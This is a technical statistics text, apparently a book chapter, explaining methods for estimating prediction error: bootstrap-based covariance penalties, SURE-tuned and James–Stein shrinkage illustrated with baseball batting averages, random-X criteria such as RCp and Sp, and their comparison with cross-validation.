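This method estimates what the optimism would be if the assumed means were true. The simulated outcomes need not be normal, so it also works for yes-or-no data. Running more repetitions reduces the simulation noise but does not correct errors in the assumed means. For the ten stores, using the soft-thresholded values as the assumed means gives 4.1 degrees of freedom, and using the raw observations gives 5.3.

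Simulating from the raw observations is the most flexible choice, and it doesn't rely on a model that may be wrong. But the observations already contain noise, and the simulation adds more. If every store were on plan, soft thresholding at 1 would use 0.32 degrees of freedom per store, but a bootstrap from the raw observations would estimate 0.48 on average.

For a linear smoother, the simulated noise should have the same variance as the real noise, σ², because this method does not divide the covariances by α. Noise with variance 0.1σ² would produce only a tenth of the correct penalty. For nonlinear methods, Oliveira and colleagues find no general rule for choosing α.

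### The coupled bootstrap

Oliveira and colleagues call their method of fitting and testing on separate noisy copies of the data the coupled bootstrap. It skips the covariance and estimates the prediction error directly:

1. Draw a noise vector ω, with independent normal entries of variance σ².
2. Make a training copy of the data, y + √α ω, and a test copy, y − ω/√α.
3. Fit the method to the training copy, and compute the sum of squared differences between its fitted values and the test copy.
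4. Subtract Σωᵢ²/α, which corrects for the extra noise in the test copy.
5. Average over B draws and divide by n.

The covariance between the two copies of an observation is σ² − σ² = 0, so they are independent if the data are normal. The estimate is therefore exactly unbiased for a method trained at the raised noise level, (1 + α)σ². *Prediction error after model search*, a 2016 forerunner, showed that a similar estimate is unbiased even when restricted to samples in which the search picks a particular model.

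The extra training noise causes a bias relative to the original problem. Oliveira and colleagues bound it at roughly α√(n/2) as a share of the risk. With 100 observations, keeping this bound below 10% requires α of at most about 0.014. The bound is often far too pessimistic. For least squares with k coefficients, the extra noise adds αkσ² to a total risk of at least kσ², so α = 0.1 keeps the bias within 10%.

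The variance from the simulation is close to 4σ²/(nBα) times the training error. For the ten stores with α = 0.1 and 100 draws, the standard deviation is about 0.15. Oliveira and colleagues recommend increasing B in proportion to 1/α. Using the same noise draws for two methods removes much of the variation from their comparison, because only the differences between their fits then matter.

In regressions with 100 observations and 200 predictors, the coupled bootstrap matched its target for all four methods tested. The perturbation method was unbiased for ridge, but at large α its estimates were far too high for the lasso and too low for a lasso tuned by cross-validation. Choosing a setting was easier than estimating the error. Tuning an image filter with the coupled bootstrap led to nearly the same setting as SURE, even at α = 0.5.

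The same construction works for correlated noise if ω has the covariance matrix of the data, as *Unbiased Estimation of Structured Prediction Error* shows.

### Noise that cancels

Liu, Panigrahi and Soloff (2024), in *Cross-Validation with Antithetic Gaussian Randomization*, removed most of the variance that a small α adds to the coupled bootstrap. Each draw contains the term (2/√α) Σωᵢ(μ̂ᵢ − yᵢ), where μ̂ᵢ comes from the original fit. This term has mean zero, but its variance grows without limit as α shrinks. Liu and colleagues make the K noise vectors sum to zero, which requires a correlation of −1/(K − 1) between every pair, so the terms cancel exactly when the draws are averaged. With K = 2, the second noise vector is the first with its signs reversed.

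Only the fit's response to the noise remains. If the fitting method is smooth, the simulation variance stays bounded as α goes to zero. For the ten stores, with 25 draws and α = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.10, compared with about 0.93 for independent noise. In a test on isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, two draws gave a more accurate estimate than leave-one-out cross-validation with 100 fits. The approach also handles logistic regression, by adding noise to summary statistics that are approximately normal.

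Chattopadhyay, Liu and Panigrahi (2026) proved in *On the optimality of antithetic randomization for cross-validation* that no other correlation shared by every pair of noise vectors keeps the variance bounded. If the fit has jumps, the simulation variance can still grow, but no faster than 1/√α, compared with 1/α for independent noise. Analysts who know where the jumps are can make the variance bounded again by subtracting a mean-zero correction term.

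With jumps, however, more draws do not remove all the instability. When α is small, the estimate picks up a jump's contribution to the penalty only from observations very close to a threshold. Few samples contain such an observation, and in those that do, the estimate is very large. A forecaster assessing a method that switches between models should therefore keep α moderate and accept some bias.

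All these simulations need a value for σ², and the coupled and antithetic versions also rely on normality. Newer work on black-box methods makes weaker assumptions about the noise. *Wild refitting for black box prediction* (2025) assumes that the noise has mean zero given the predictors but does not specify its distribution. It treats the predictors as fixed and gives time series as a natural example, because there the predictors are points in time. *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (2026) also evaluates black-box methods by refitting them, but its theory assumes that the functions they can fit are sufficiently smooth.

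## Choosing how far to shrink many forecasts at once

A forecaster with one noisy figure for each of many stores, towns or players can use each figure as its own forecast. If the noise is normal with known variance σ², these raw forecasts have a total risk of nσ² over n quantities. Pulling them all towards a common value adds bias but reduces variance, and the forecaster can use SURE to decide how far to pull.

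### One factor for every forecast

The simplest version multiplies every observation by the same factor c. Write ‖y‖² for the sum of the squared observations. Each residual is (1 − c)yᵢ and each slope is c, so SURE for the total risk is

(1 − c)²‖y‖² + 2nσ²c − nσ².

This is lowest where (1 − c)‖y‖² = nσ², which gives

c = 1 − nσ²/‖y‖².

If ‖y‖² is less than nσ², the formula gives a negative factor, and the forecaster uses zero instead.

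The formula compares ‖y‖², the sum of the squared observations, with nσ², the value expected from noise alone. The expected value of ‖y‖² is ‖μ‖² + nσ², where ‖μ‖² is the sum of the squared true means. Replacing ‖y‖² with this expectation gives c = ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + nσ²), the factor a forecaster who knew the true means would choose.

For the ten stores in the soft-thresholding example, the squares add up to 19.1 and σ² is 1, so c = 1 − 10/19.1 = 0.48. The store that was 3.1 points above plan gets a forecast of 1.5 points above.

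Kasy (2017), in *Shrinkage in the Normal means model*, derives the same factor in two other ways. One treats the true means as normal draws around zero and estimates their variance from the data. The other uses regression. Regressing the observations on the true means gives a slope of about 1, but a forecaster needs to regress the true means on the observations. The slope of that second regression is below 1 because noise makes the observations more spread out than the means.

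### Why James–Stein shrinkage always lowers the total risk

The rule that James and Stein published in 1961 has n − 2 in place of n:

μ̂ᵢ = (1 − (n − 2)σ²/‖y‖²) yᵢ.

The factor now depends on the data, which affects the slopes. A larger yᵢ raises its own forecast directly, and it also raises ‖y‖², which weakens the shrinkage. The slope is therefore

∂μ̂ᵢ/∂yᵢ = 1 − (n − 2)σ²/‖y‖² + 2(n − 2)σ²yᵢ²/‖y‖⁴.

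Adding up the n slopes gives the divergence,

D = n − (n − 2)²σ²/‖y‖².

The squared residuals add up to (n − 2)²σ⁴/‖y‖². SURE for the total risk is this sum plus 2σ²D minus nσ², or

nσ² − (n − 2)²σ⁴/‖y‖².

If n is at least 3, the amount subtracted from nσ² is positive in every sample, so its expectation is positive. Because SURE is unbiased, the true risk of the rule is below nσ², the risk of the raw forecasts, whatever the true means are. The rule does not shrink at all when n is 2, and the proof fails when n is 1 because 1/y² has an infinite expectation.

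With any constant a in place of n − 2, the same calculation gives a reduction in SURE of a(2n − 4 − a)σ⁴/‖y‖², which is largest at a = n − 2. Minimising SURE over c gives a = n instead, and the reduction is then n(n − 4)σ⁴/‖y‖², which is positive only if n is at least 5. The two constants differ because the formula for a fixed c does not account for c changing with the data. Tibshirani and Rosset prove the result for n ≥ 5 with negative factors set to zero. They also show that the James–Stein rule, with the same cut-off, always has lower risk than the SURE-tuned rule. The difference is small, since total risk exceeds that of the best fixed factor by at most 4σ² for the SURE-tuned rule and at most 2σ² for James–Stein.

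How much a forecaster gains from shrinking depends on the true means. If they are all zero, the total risk is 2σ² instead of nσ². For other cases, Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give an upper bound on the risk. With ten quantities and σ² = 1, the raw forecasts have a risk of 10. The bound is 6.4 if the true means are typically about 1 in size, and 9.94 if they are typically about 10. The proof doesn't require the quantities to be related, so a forecaster could shrink store sales and rainfall together, but would gain almost nothing unless the true means were close to the target relative to the noise.

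The proof also holds for shrinkage towards any guesses fixed in advance, which can be nonzero and can differ between quantities. If the target is instead the average of the observations, the constant becomes n − 3, because the target is estimated from the same data, and the forecaster needs at least four quantities.

### Batting averages in 1970

Statisticians were slow to use James–Stein shrinkage. According to Efron and Morris, the statistician John Tukey said in 1972 that a similar procedure would gain no more than ten percent in practice. Efron and Morris tested the method on baseball, where they could compare the forecasts with results from the rest of the season.

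A batting average is a player's hits divided by his official attempts, called at-bats. Efron and Morris took the averages of 18 major league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and forecast each player's average for the rest of the season. They wanted to include an unusually good hitter, to test shrinkage on a hard case, and chose Roberto Clemente. He had 45 at-bats when the *New York Times* published its figures on April 26. The rule requires equal variances, so for the other 17 they took every player the newspaper listed with exactly 45 at-bats that week or the next.

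The variance of a batting average depends on the player's true ability, which is unknown. Efron and Morris therefore transformed each average y into

x = √45 × arcsin(2y − 1),

which has a variance close to 1 for any plausible ability. Clemente's .400 becomes −1.35. The 18 transformed values average −3.275, and the estimated factor is 0.209, so each forecast keeps about a fifth of the player's distance from the average. The raw averages ran from .156 to .400, but the shrunken forecasts ran only from .239 to .290.

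On the transformed scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken forecasts, which were closer for 15 of the 18 players. On the batting-average scale, shrinking reduced the root-mean-square error from .065 to .035.

Using only the first 45 at-bats, SURE estimates a total risk of 6.1 for the shrunken forecasts and 18 for the raw ones. The observed totals also include luck in the remaining at-bats, which would add about 3 to each on average. As Efron and Morris point out, the ratio of 3.5 between the observed totals therefore understates the advantage of shrinkage.

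Most of the improvement came from the target. Forecasting the 18 players' average for every player would have given a total error of about 5.7, not much worse than 5.01. Efron and Morris also say they chose their examples expecting the method to do well, and the test covers only 18 players in one season. The method can therefore reduce error by far more than ten percent, but this test is too limited to show that it usually does.

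### The unusual individual

Shrinkage gave a worse forecast than the raw average for three players, including Clemente. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, so his raw average of .400 was too high by .054 and the shrunken forecast of .290 was too low by .056. The difference is trivial, but the underlying objection is serious, because the theorem concerns total error and a team deciding what to pay Clemente does not care how well the method forecasts the other 17 players. With 18 players, the shrunken forecast for a single player can have up to 4.6 times the risk of his raw average.

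Efron and Morris limit the shrinkage by keeping each forecast as close as possible to the James–Stein value without moving it more than a set distance from the player's raw average. A setting s gives the share of the James–Stein reduction in risk that the limited version keeps. At s = 0.8, no forecast may move by more than 0.68 standard deviations, and the highest possible risk for one player falls from 4.6 to 1.52 times that of the raw average.

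| Forecast | Total squared error | Clemente (actual .346) | Munson (actual .316) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 17.56 | .400 | .178 |
| James–Stein | 5.01 | .290 | .244 |
| Limited, s = 0.9 | 4.49 | .334 | .233 |
| Limited, s = 0.8 | 5.83 | .351 | .218 |

The limit produced a much better forecast for Clemente and a worse one for Thurman Munson, who had started the season badly and then recovered. An extreme figure may reflect unusual ability or luck, and the limit restricts shrinkage in either case. Clemente's record in earlier years set him apart, but the 45 at-bats do not include it. A forecaster who has such a record can use it as that player's own target, and the guarantee on total error still holds if the targets do not depend on the new data.

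### Unequal amounts of data

Few forecasting problems supply exactly 45 observations for everyone. Suppose observation i has its own known variance Aᵢ. A single factor would then shrink a reliable figure as much as an unreliable one, so forecasters usually let the factor depend on the variance:

μ̂ᵢ = m + [λ/(λ + Aᵢ)] (yᵢ − m).

Here m is the target, and λ is the spread of the true means around it. On the scale used for the 2005 batting data below, a player with N at-bats has a variance of about 1/(4N). If λ is 0.002, the estimate for a player with 25 at-bats keeps 17% of its distance from the target, and the estimate for one with 160 at-bats keeps 56%.

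Unequal shrinkage can change the order of the forecasts. Efron and Morris estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The highest observed rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The next was 21% above, with a standard deviation of 4 points. After shrinkage, the estimates for these two cities were 3.5% and 19% above expectation, respectively.

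Xie, Kou and Brown (2012), in *SURE Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Hierarchical Model*, choose λ and m by minimising SURE, which for fixed values of both is

Σ { [Aᵢ/(λ + Aᵢ)]² (yᵢ − m)² + 2Aᵢλ/(λ + Aᵢ) − Aᵢ }.

The three terms are the squared residual, the penalty and the noise variance. The usual alternative is to assume that the true means are normally distributed around m with variance λ, and to estimate m and λ by maximum likelihood. Under that assumption, (yᵢ − m)²/(λ + Aᵢ) has expectation 1. In both methods, the estimate of λ is the value at which a weighted average of these ratios equals 1. Maximum likelihood weights each ratio by 1/(λ + Aᵢ), so the most precise observations count most. The SURE weights are [Aᵢ/(λ + Aᵢ)]², which are largest for the noisiest observations, where the amount of shrinkage matters most. If all the noise variances are equal, the two methods give the same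 λ.

Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of quantities grows, the error of the SURE-tuned forecasts approaches that of the best λ and m in hindsight. This holds even if the true means are related to the variances, and neither the means nor the noise has to be normal. The variances must be known or come from separate data. A more flexible version drops the formula for the shrinkage factors and requires only that noisier observations be shrunk at least as much as more precise ones.

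*Optimal shrinkage estimation in heteroscedastic hierarchical linear models* (2015) extends the approach by adding predictors, so a forecaster can shrink each store's forecast towards a regression forecast instead of a common average. *Stein's unbiased risk estimate and Hyvärinen's score matching* (2025) uses SURE to train more flexible shrinkage rules. In simulations with equal variances, one of these rules had almost the same risk as the best rule available to an analyst who knows the distribution of the true means.

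### Batting averages in 2005

Brown (2008), in *In-season prediction of batting averages*, repeated the baseball test on a much larger scale. He used the first three months of the 2005 season to forecast the other three for every major league player with at least 11 at-bats. There were 567 such players in the first half, and 499 of them also had at least 11 at-bats in the second. He transformed H hits in N at-bats into

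x = arcsin √((H + 1/4)/(N + 1/2)),

where the added fractions remove most of the bias for players with few at-bats. His error measure is the total squared error minus the part due to chance in the second half, divided by the same figure for the raw forecasts. Xie and colleagues later applied their methods to the same data.

| Forecast | All players | Nonpitchers | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw first-half figure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
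| Average of the group | 0.852 | 0.378 | 0.127 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.902 | 0.398 | 0.117 |
| James–Stein, adapted | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.164 |
| SURE, towards the average | 0.505 | 0.278 | 0.123 |
| SURE, flexible factors | 0.409 | 0.261 | 0.081 |

Maximum likelihood did badly on the full data because good hitters get more at-bats. Brown explains that the method gives most weight to these players, whose averages are close together. It therefore estimates a small λ and shrinks everyone too much. SURE depends less on these players, and the flexible version reduced the error to 41% of the raw figure. A likelihood method by Jiang and Zhang reduced it further on all players, to about 30%.

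Grouping is another answer to the objection about unusual individuals, and here it mattered more than the choice of shrinkage method. Pitchers hit .153 on average in the first half and everyone else hit .255, so a common target is wrong for both. Forecasting each player at his group's average gave an error of at most 38% of the raw figure over all players, compared with 41% for flexible SURE on the undivided data. Applying SURE within each group reduced the error further. Grouping helped less when Efron and Morris divided 17 simulated error rates into two groups by sample size, where the total error fell only from 10.2 to 9.9.

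In Brown's simulations, the difference between two shrinkage methods for nonpitchers had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.20, so methods that are close in the table could easily rank differently in another season. The only result he regards as certain is that the raw forecasts are worst. How much shrinkage helps depends on how much data there are. With only one month of batting, none of his methods did better than the group averages. With five months, the raw forecasts for nonpitchers were almost as good as their group average, and some shrinkage methods were noticeably better than both.

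The number of quantities matters too, because the guarantees for SURE with unequal variances apply only as that number grows. Xie and colleagues also estimated average house prices in about 20 areas of Sheffield from samples of 10% to 20% of the sales. Using SURE to choose both λ and the target gave errors about equal to those of the raw sample averages or up to 10% higher. Maximum likelihood gave errors 19% to 27% lower than the raw averages did. Flexible SURE with the overall average as its target reduced the error most, by 44% to 48%, and they recommend that version when there are few groups.

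## New predictor values and the comparison with cross-validation

The variance of a straight-line trend fitted to five equally spaced periods averages 0.4σ² over those periods, so its fixed-X prediction error is 1.4σ². But a forecaster wants to predict period six, where the line's variance is 1.1σ² and the prediction error is 2.1σ², even if the true trend is straight.

For least squares, the covariance penalty is exactly right for new outcomes at the old predictor values and usually too small for outcomes at new values. The fit at an old value has variance σ²Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the weight of the observation in its own fitted value. This weight cannot exceed 1, so the variance is at most σ², whereas the variance at a new value has no such limit.

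Period six lies outside the range of the data. Most of the theory concerns a milder problem, random-X prediction, in which the new predictor values come from the same distribution as the old ones.

### Excess bias and excess variance

Rosset and Tibshirani split the additional error into two parts. Let B and V be the average squared bias and variance of the fit at the old predictor values. Then

prediction error at old values = σ² + B + V

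prediction error at new values = σ² + B + V + B⁺ + V⁺.

The excess bias B⁺ and excess variance V⁺ are the increases in squared bias and variance at a newly drawn predictor value. The analysis assumes independent observations and noise that does not depend on the predictors. For least squares, neither excess can be negative.

The argument for the variance is easiest with one predictor and no intercept. The fit at x₀ then has variance σ²x₀²/Σxᵢ². This variance averages σ²/n over the old values in every sample. A new x₀ is independent of the sample, so the average variance of the fit there is σ²E[x²] × E[1/Σxᵢ²]. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so this is at least σ²E[x²]/(nE[x²]) = σ²/n. Samples whose predictor values lie close to zero determine the slope poorly, and they raise the average variance by more than well-spread samples lower it. A matrix version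 of the inequality covers several predictors.

To find the bias, we fit the model to the true means, without noise, at one set of n predictor values. We then draw a second set of n values from the same distribution, so the best fit to the true means in that set also has an average squared error of B. The first set's fit can do no better on the second set, so the squared bias at new values is at least B. If the regression model is correct, the bias is zero at both old and new values, so B⁺ is zero.

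### Normal predictors and RCp

Suppose the p predictors are normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Ω. The variance of the fit at a new value x₀ is σ²x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀, and its average over x₀ and X is

σ² tr(Ω E[(XᵀX)⁻¹]).

For normal predictors, XᵀX has a Wishart distribution, the matrix counterpart of the chi-squared. Its inverse has expectation Ω⁻¹/(n − p − 1), provided that p is less than n − 1. The two matrices cancel, which leaves V + V⁺ = σ²p/(n − p − 1). Subtracting V = σ²p/n gives

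V⁺ = σ² (p/n) (p + 1)/(n − p − 1).

Because Ω has dropped out, correlation among the predictors makes no difference. Rosset and Tibshirani add this amount to Cp and call the result RCp:

RCp = RSS/n + (σ²p/n) [2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1)].

RCp is an unbiased estimate of random-X prediction error if the model is correct and the predictors are normal. With n = 100 and σ² = 1, the expected errors of a correct model are as follows.

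| Predictors, p | Training error | Fixed-X prediction error | Random-X prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 5.21 |
| 95 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 24.75 |

The excess variance is 0.002 with four predictors, which a forecaster can ignore, but 0.52 with 50. With 50 predictors, Cp accounts for only two-thirds of the gap between training error and random-X prediction error. The correction also affects model selection. To justify its inclusion, a 51st predictor has to lower the RSS by 2σ² under Cp and by about 5σ² under RCp.

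Fixed-X and random-X error can be nearly equal even when the fitted line is much less accurate at some predictor values. The electricity company with 60 days of records and one predictor, temperature, would have a fixed-X error of 1.033σ² and a random-X error of about 1.034σ². But on a day three standard deviations from the average temperature, the variance of the fitted line is about 0.17σ², five times its average over the sample. Such days are rare, so they hardly affect the random-X error.

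A company that knows tomorrow's temperature can put it directly into the variance formula. *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* (2022) observes that methods for estimating prediction error usually don't use the predictor values in the test data. Rosset and Tibshirani suggest a related way to use predictor values that have no outcomes. If the company had decades of temperature records but only 60 days of demand data, it could average the variance formula over all those temperatures, without assuming that they are normally distributed.

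### When the noise variance is unknown

Replacing σ² in RCp with the model's own estimate, RSS/(n − p), gives

RSS × (n − 1)/[(n − p)(n − p − 1)].

This is Sp, a criterion that John Tukey proposed in 1967. It is close to GCV, the training error divided by (1 − p/n)². In the example with 50 predictors and an RSS of 50, Sp is 2.02 and GCV is 2.00, so both are close to the random-X error and far above the fixed-X error of 1.50.

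Estimating the noise variance σ² makes the criterion much less stable. With normal noise, the standard deviation in this example is 0.10 for RCp with known σ² and 0.40 for Sp, so the variance of Sp is about 16 times as large, the same increase as for GCV. RCp has this advantage only if σ² is known. An error of 25% in the assumed σ² would shift RCp by 0.38, nearly one standard deviation of Sp.

Sp handles a wrong model better than RCp does. RCp includes the average squared bias B, because B raises the training error, but omits the excess bias B⁺, which does not affect the training error. Sp multiplies the whole RSS by a factor, which at p/n = 0.5 inflates B about fourfold. At that ratio, Sp is therefore correct only if the squared bias at new predictor values is about four times the squared bias at old ones. Rosset and Tibshirani see no reason to expect this in general. One exception is the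 case that Tukey and others originally studied, in which the predictors and the outcome are jointly normal. Omitting a predictor then only increases the noise variance, so every smaller model is also correct.

### Leave-one-out cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates random-X error without a formula for the excess terms. For least squares, the shortcut behind GCV gives all n leave-one-out errors from a single fit.

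To derive the shortcut, call the leave-one-out prediction μ̃ᵢ. If yᵢ had been exactly μ̃ᵢ, adding it to the sample would not have changed the fit, since it would already lie on it. The actual observation differs from this hypothetical one by yᵢ − μ̃ᵢ, and the fitted value moves by Hᵢᵢ times that difference. So μ̂ᵢ − μ̃ᵢ = Hᵢᵢ(yᵢ − μ̃ᵢ), and therefore

yᵢ − μ̃ᵢ = (yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)/(1 − Hᵢᵢ).

In the five-period trend, leaving out the last period multiplies its residual by 2.5, because that period's weight is 0.6, while leaving out the middle period increases its residual by only a quarter. For a correct model, the average squared leave-one-out error is 1.82σ², compared with 1.40σ² for fixed X and 2.10σ² for period six. Cross-validation therefore still understates the error of the period-six forecast. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* warns that people often call cross-validation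 an "out-of-sample" method, which is dangerous if they take it to cover prediction at specific points outside the data.

For random-X prediction, leave-one-out cross-validation is nearly unbiased, whatever the true relationship. Its estimate is slightly too high because each fit uses one observation fewer. With 100 observations and 50 normal predictors, its expectation is 2.04 instead of 2.02. Leaving out larger groups increases this bias. With ten groups, each fit uses 90 observations and the expected estimate is 2.28, and with five groups it is 2.72. Rosset and Tibshirani found in their simulations of least squares that larger groups also increased the variance of the estimate, although some textbooks recommend them for reducing it.

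They also combine leave-one-out with RCp. If the model is correct, the fit's variance contributes (σ²/n) Σ Hᵢᵢ/(1 − Hᵢᵢ) to the expected leave-one-out error. This amount depends on the particular predictor values in the sample. Their criterion, RCp⁺, replaces it with the theoretical average for normal predictors:

RCp⁺ = leave-one-out error − (σ²/n) Σ Hᵢᵢ/(1 − Hᵢᵢ) + σ²p/(n − p − 1).

RCp⁺ keeps the estimate of excess bias that is implicit in leave-one-out cross-validation, but it requires a known σ² and well-behaved predictors. It can improve only modestly on leave-one-out, because for given predictor values the two error estimates differ by a constant, and noise in the outcomes therefore affects both equally.

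### Heavy tails and nonlinear relationships

Rosset and Tibshirani compared the criteria in simulations with 100 observations. They drew the predictors from a normal distribution, a uniform distribution, or a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The true mean was either the sum of the predictors, which a linear regression can fit, or proportional to the sum of their absolute values, which it can't fit.

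With 50 predictors, the formula for excess variance was very accurate for normal predictors and nearly as accurate for uniform ones. For heavy-tailed predictors, the true excess variance was considerably higher than the formula gave. When the relationship was nonlinear, the excess bias was larger than the bias at the old predictor values, so a criterion that omits the excess bias leaves out more than half of the total squared bias.

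RCp was by far the most accurate criterion when the relationship was linear. Even with heavy-tailed predictors, where it was biased, its mean squared error was a third to a fifth that of the other criteria. When the relationship was nonlinear, its mean squared error was up to ten times that of leave-one-out cross-validation. RCp⁺ improved on leave-one-out by only 0.1% to 0.7% for normal and uniform predictors.

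Sp was usually a little more accurate than leave-one-out, even in nonlinear cases it was not designed for. But in a second set of simulations, with ten predictors and an extremely strong nonlinear effect, Sp was badly biased for normal predictors. Like GCV, Sp in effect gives every observation the average weight, which works poorly when the model's largest errors occur at observations with unusually large weights.

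These results concern the accuracy of the error estimates. Rosset and Tibshirani did not test which criterion selects the best model, and a biased criterion can still rank models correctly if its bias is similar for all of them.

### Methods that do better at new values

Ridge regression can have a lower error at new predictor values than at old ones. Its excess bias is never negative, but its excess variance is negative when the shrinkage penalty λ is large enough. With a very large λ, the prediction at x₀ is approximately

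(1/λ) Σ (x₀ᵀxⱼ) yⱼ,

so each outcome gets a weight that depends on how similar its predictors are to x₀. At an old value, the sum includes the observation itself, which matches perfectly and gets a large weight. Its noise therefore goes straight into its own fitted value. At a new value the sum has no such term.

For independent standard normal predictors, the ratio of ridge regression's variance at new predictor values to its variance at the original ones tends to n/(n + p + 1) as the penalty λ grows. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated 300 observations of 100 predictors that had no effect on the outcome. The variance was lower at new values once λ exceeded about 250, and the ratio approached its limit of 0.75. Ridge had no bias because the true means were all zero, so its prediction error was also lower at new values.

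An average of the k nearest observations has no excess variance, because it averages k independent noise terms at any point. It probably has excess bias, because all k neighbours of a new value are some distance away, while the neighbours of an old value include the observation at that value, whose true mean is the one being estimated.

### Cross-validation as a noisy covariance penalty

Efron's 2004 paper connects the two approaches through the Rao–Blackwell theorem, by which averaging an estimate over irrelevant randomness cannot increase its variance. As Zhang explains, cross-validation implicitly adds a correction to the training error, equal to the squared leave-one-out error minus the squared residual. If we hold the other observations fixed and replace yᵢ with artificial outcomes whose mean is the leave-one-out prediction μ̃ᵢ, the average correction over these outcomes is approximately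 the covariance penalty.

Least squares makes the approximation explicit. By the shortcut formula, the correction for observation i is

(yᵢ − μ̃ᵢ)² − (yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² = (2Hᵢᵢ − Hᵢᵢ²)(yᵢ − μ̃ᵢ)².

If the artificial outcomes have variance σ², the correction averages σ²(2Hᵢᵢ − Hᵢᵢ²), which is close to the covariance penalty 2σ²Hᵢᵢ when Hᵢᵢ is small. Cross-validation in effect estimates σ² from a single squared error for each observation. If the outcomes are normal, the correction for one observation has a standard deviation 1.4 times its mean. The covariance penalty doesn't have this noise because it uses σ² itself.

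Zhang finds it unsurprising that an estimate of a fixed quantity varies less than a correction that changes with each outcome, and points out that the forecaster cares about the variance of the whole error estimate. For the mean of ten observations with σ² = 4 and normal noise, this is easy to calculate:

| Method | Expected estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance penalty, σ² known | 4.40 | 1.70 |
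| Covariance penalty, σ² estimated | 4.40 | 2.07 |
| Leave-one-out | 4.44 | 2.10 |

The true prediction error is 4.40. In this case, the covariance penalty has an advantage over cross-validation almost entirely because σ² is known. The advantage nearly disappears if the forecaster has to estimate σ² from the same ten values.

*Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* reports a larger advantage in the simulation with 200 transplant patients and 17 coefficients. Cross-validation left out ten patients at a time. The covariance penalty used a parametric bootstrap, which simulated new outcomes from the fitted logistic regression. Two other methods resampled the patients with replacement. The 632 rule gives a weight of 0.632 to the error on patients missing from a resample and 0.368 to the training error. The out-of-bag estimate comes from a random forest, which averages many decision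 trees, and predicts each patient's outcome using only trees grown without that patient. The table gives each estimate's root-mean-square difference from the true total deviance, which averaged about 214.

| Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Training error | 54.2 |
| Cross-validation | 48.8 |
| 632 rule | 40.7 |
| Covariance penalty | 34.8 |
| Out-of-bag, random forest | 31.6 |

The covariance penalty's typical error was 71% of cross-validation's. The out-of-bag estimate did even better, although it measures the error of a random forest, not the logistic regression. According to the article, this may be due to chance.

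In Efron's simulation of small data sets, both the cross-validation estimate and the covariance penalty tended to fall when the true error of the particular model rose. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2023) write in *Cross-Validation* that, ideally, cross-validation would estimate the error of the model at hand. In this simulation it estimated only the average error over repeated data sets.

### When the model is not believable

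The transplant simulation favoured the covariance penalty because the bootstrap drew its outcomes from the same type of model that had generated the data. Forecasters rarely know that they have assumed the right type of model, and if the assumed model is wrong, the penalty tends to be too small. Efron acknowledged in his reply to Zhang and other discussants that covariance penalties perform better "at the expense of increased assumptions".

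Suppose the noise variance in the five-period trend is 4 in the first and last periods and 1 in the other three. The end periods have the largest weights, so the correct penalty is (2/5)(0.6 × 4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 × 4) = 2.24. A forecaster who assumed a common variance equal to the true average, 2.2, would add only 1.76. Leave-one-out does not assume a common variance, because it corrects each period using that period's own residual.

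The choice of model for simulating outcomes matters too. The comment printed before Zhang's compared the parametric bootstrap with a data-perturbation method that does not rely on a model for the means, using both to assess models selected by AIC. The bootstrap had the larger mean squared error in four of five settings, with 877 compared with 473 in the worst. Simulating from a larger model than the one being assessed reduces the bias from the simulation model but makes the estimate more variable.

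*Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* says cross-validation is overwhelmingly popular because it is nearly unbiased whatever the true model. Cross-validation still requires independent observations, and it can be far off in a small sample. For the fourth-degree polynomial fitted to 20 points, leave-one-out gave an estimate of 3.59, while the actual error was 2.40. A single point accounted for 40% of the estimate. The covariance penalty was not much closer in this sample. Cp gave 3.31 with the polynomial's own variance estimate.

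The covariance penalty is therefore more accurate when the series is short, the predictors are few and a reliable outside estimate of the noise is available. If the noise estimate comes from the same regression, the two methods are nearly equivalent, and cross-validation is the better choice when the forecaster doubts the model.

### More parameters than observations

A regression with at least as many linearly independent predictors as observations can fit the data perfectly, and such a fit is called an interpolator. With more predictors than observations, there are infinitely many perfect fits, and a common choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

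These fits all have n classical degrees of freedom and a prediction error of 2σ² at the old predictor values, because they all repeat the data there. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* points out that the error of some interpolators at new values falls towards σ² as the sample grows. These interpolators are smooth between the old points, so the noise affects them much less at new values.

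Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, adjust the count for linear methods. Let h be the list of weights that the prediction at a new value gives to the n observations, and let ‖h‖² be the sum of their squares. Their predictive degrees of freedom are

tr(H) + (n/2) [E‖h‖² − tr(HᵀH)/n].

The bracket is the excess variance divided by σ². Its weights are squared because a prediction at a new predictor value can have a negative covariance with an old outcome, and negative weights also add variance. In a regression through the origin, for instance, a high outcome at a positive predictor value lowers the prediction at a negative one.

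For 50 normal predictors and 100 observations, the formula gives an average of 76 predictive degrees of freedom, so the random-X optimism is 2 × 76/100 = 1.52. For an interpolator, the formula simplifies to n/2 + (n/2)E‖h‖². If the predictors are independent standard normal variables, the interpolator with the smallest coefficient norm averages 152 predictive degrees of freedom with 150 predictors and 75 with 300. Once there are more predictors than observations, adding more therefore makes the predictions less sensitive to noise.

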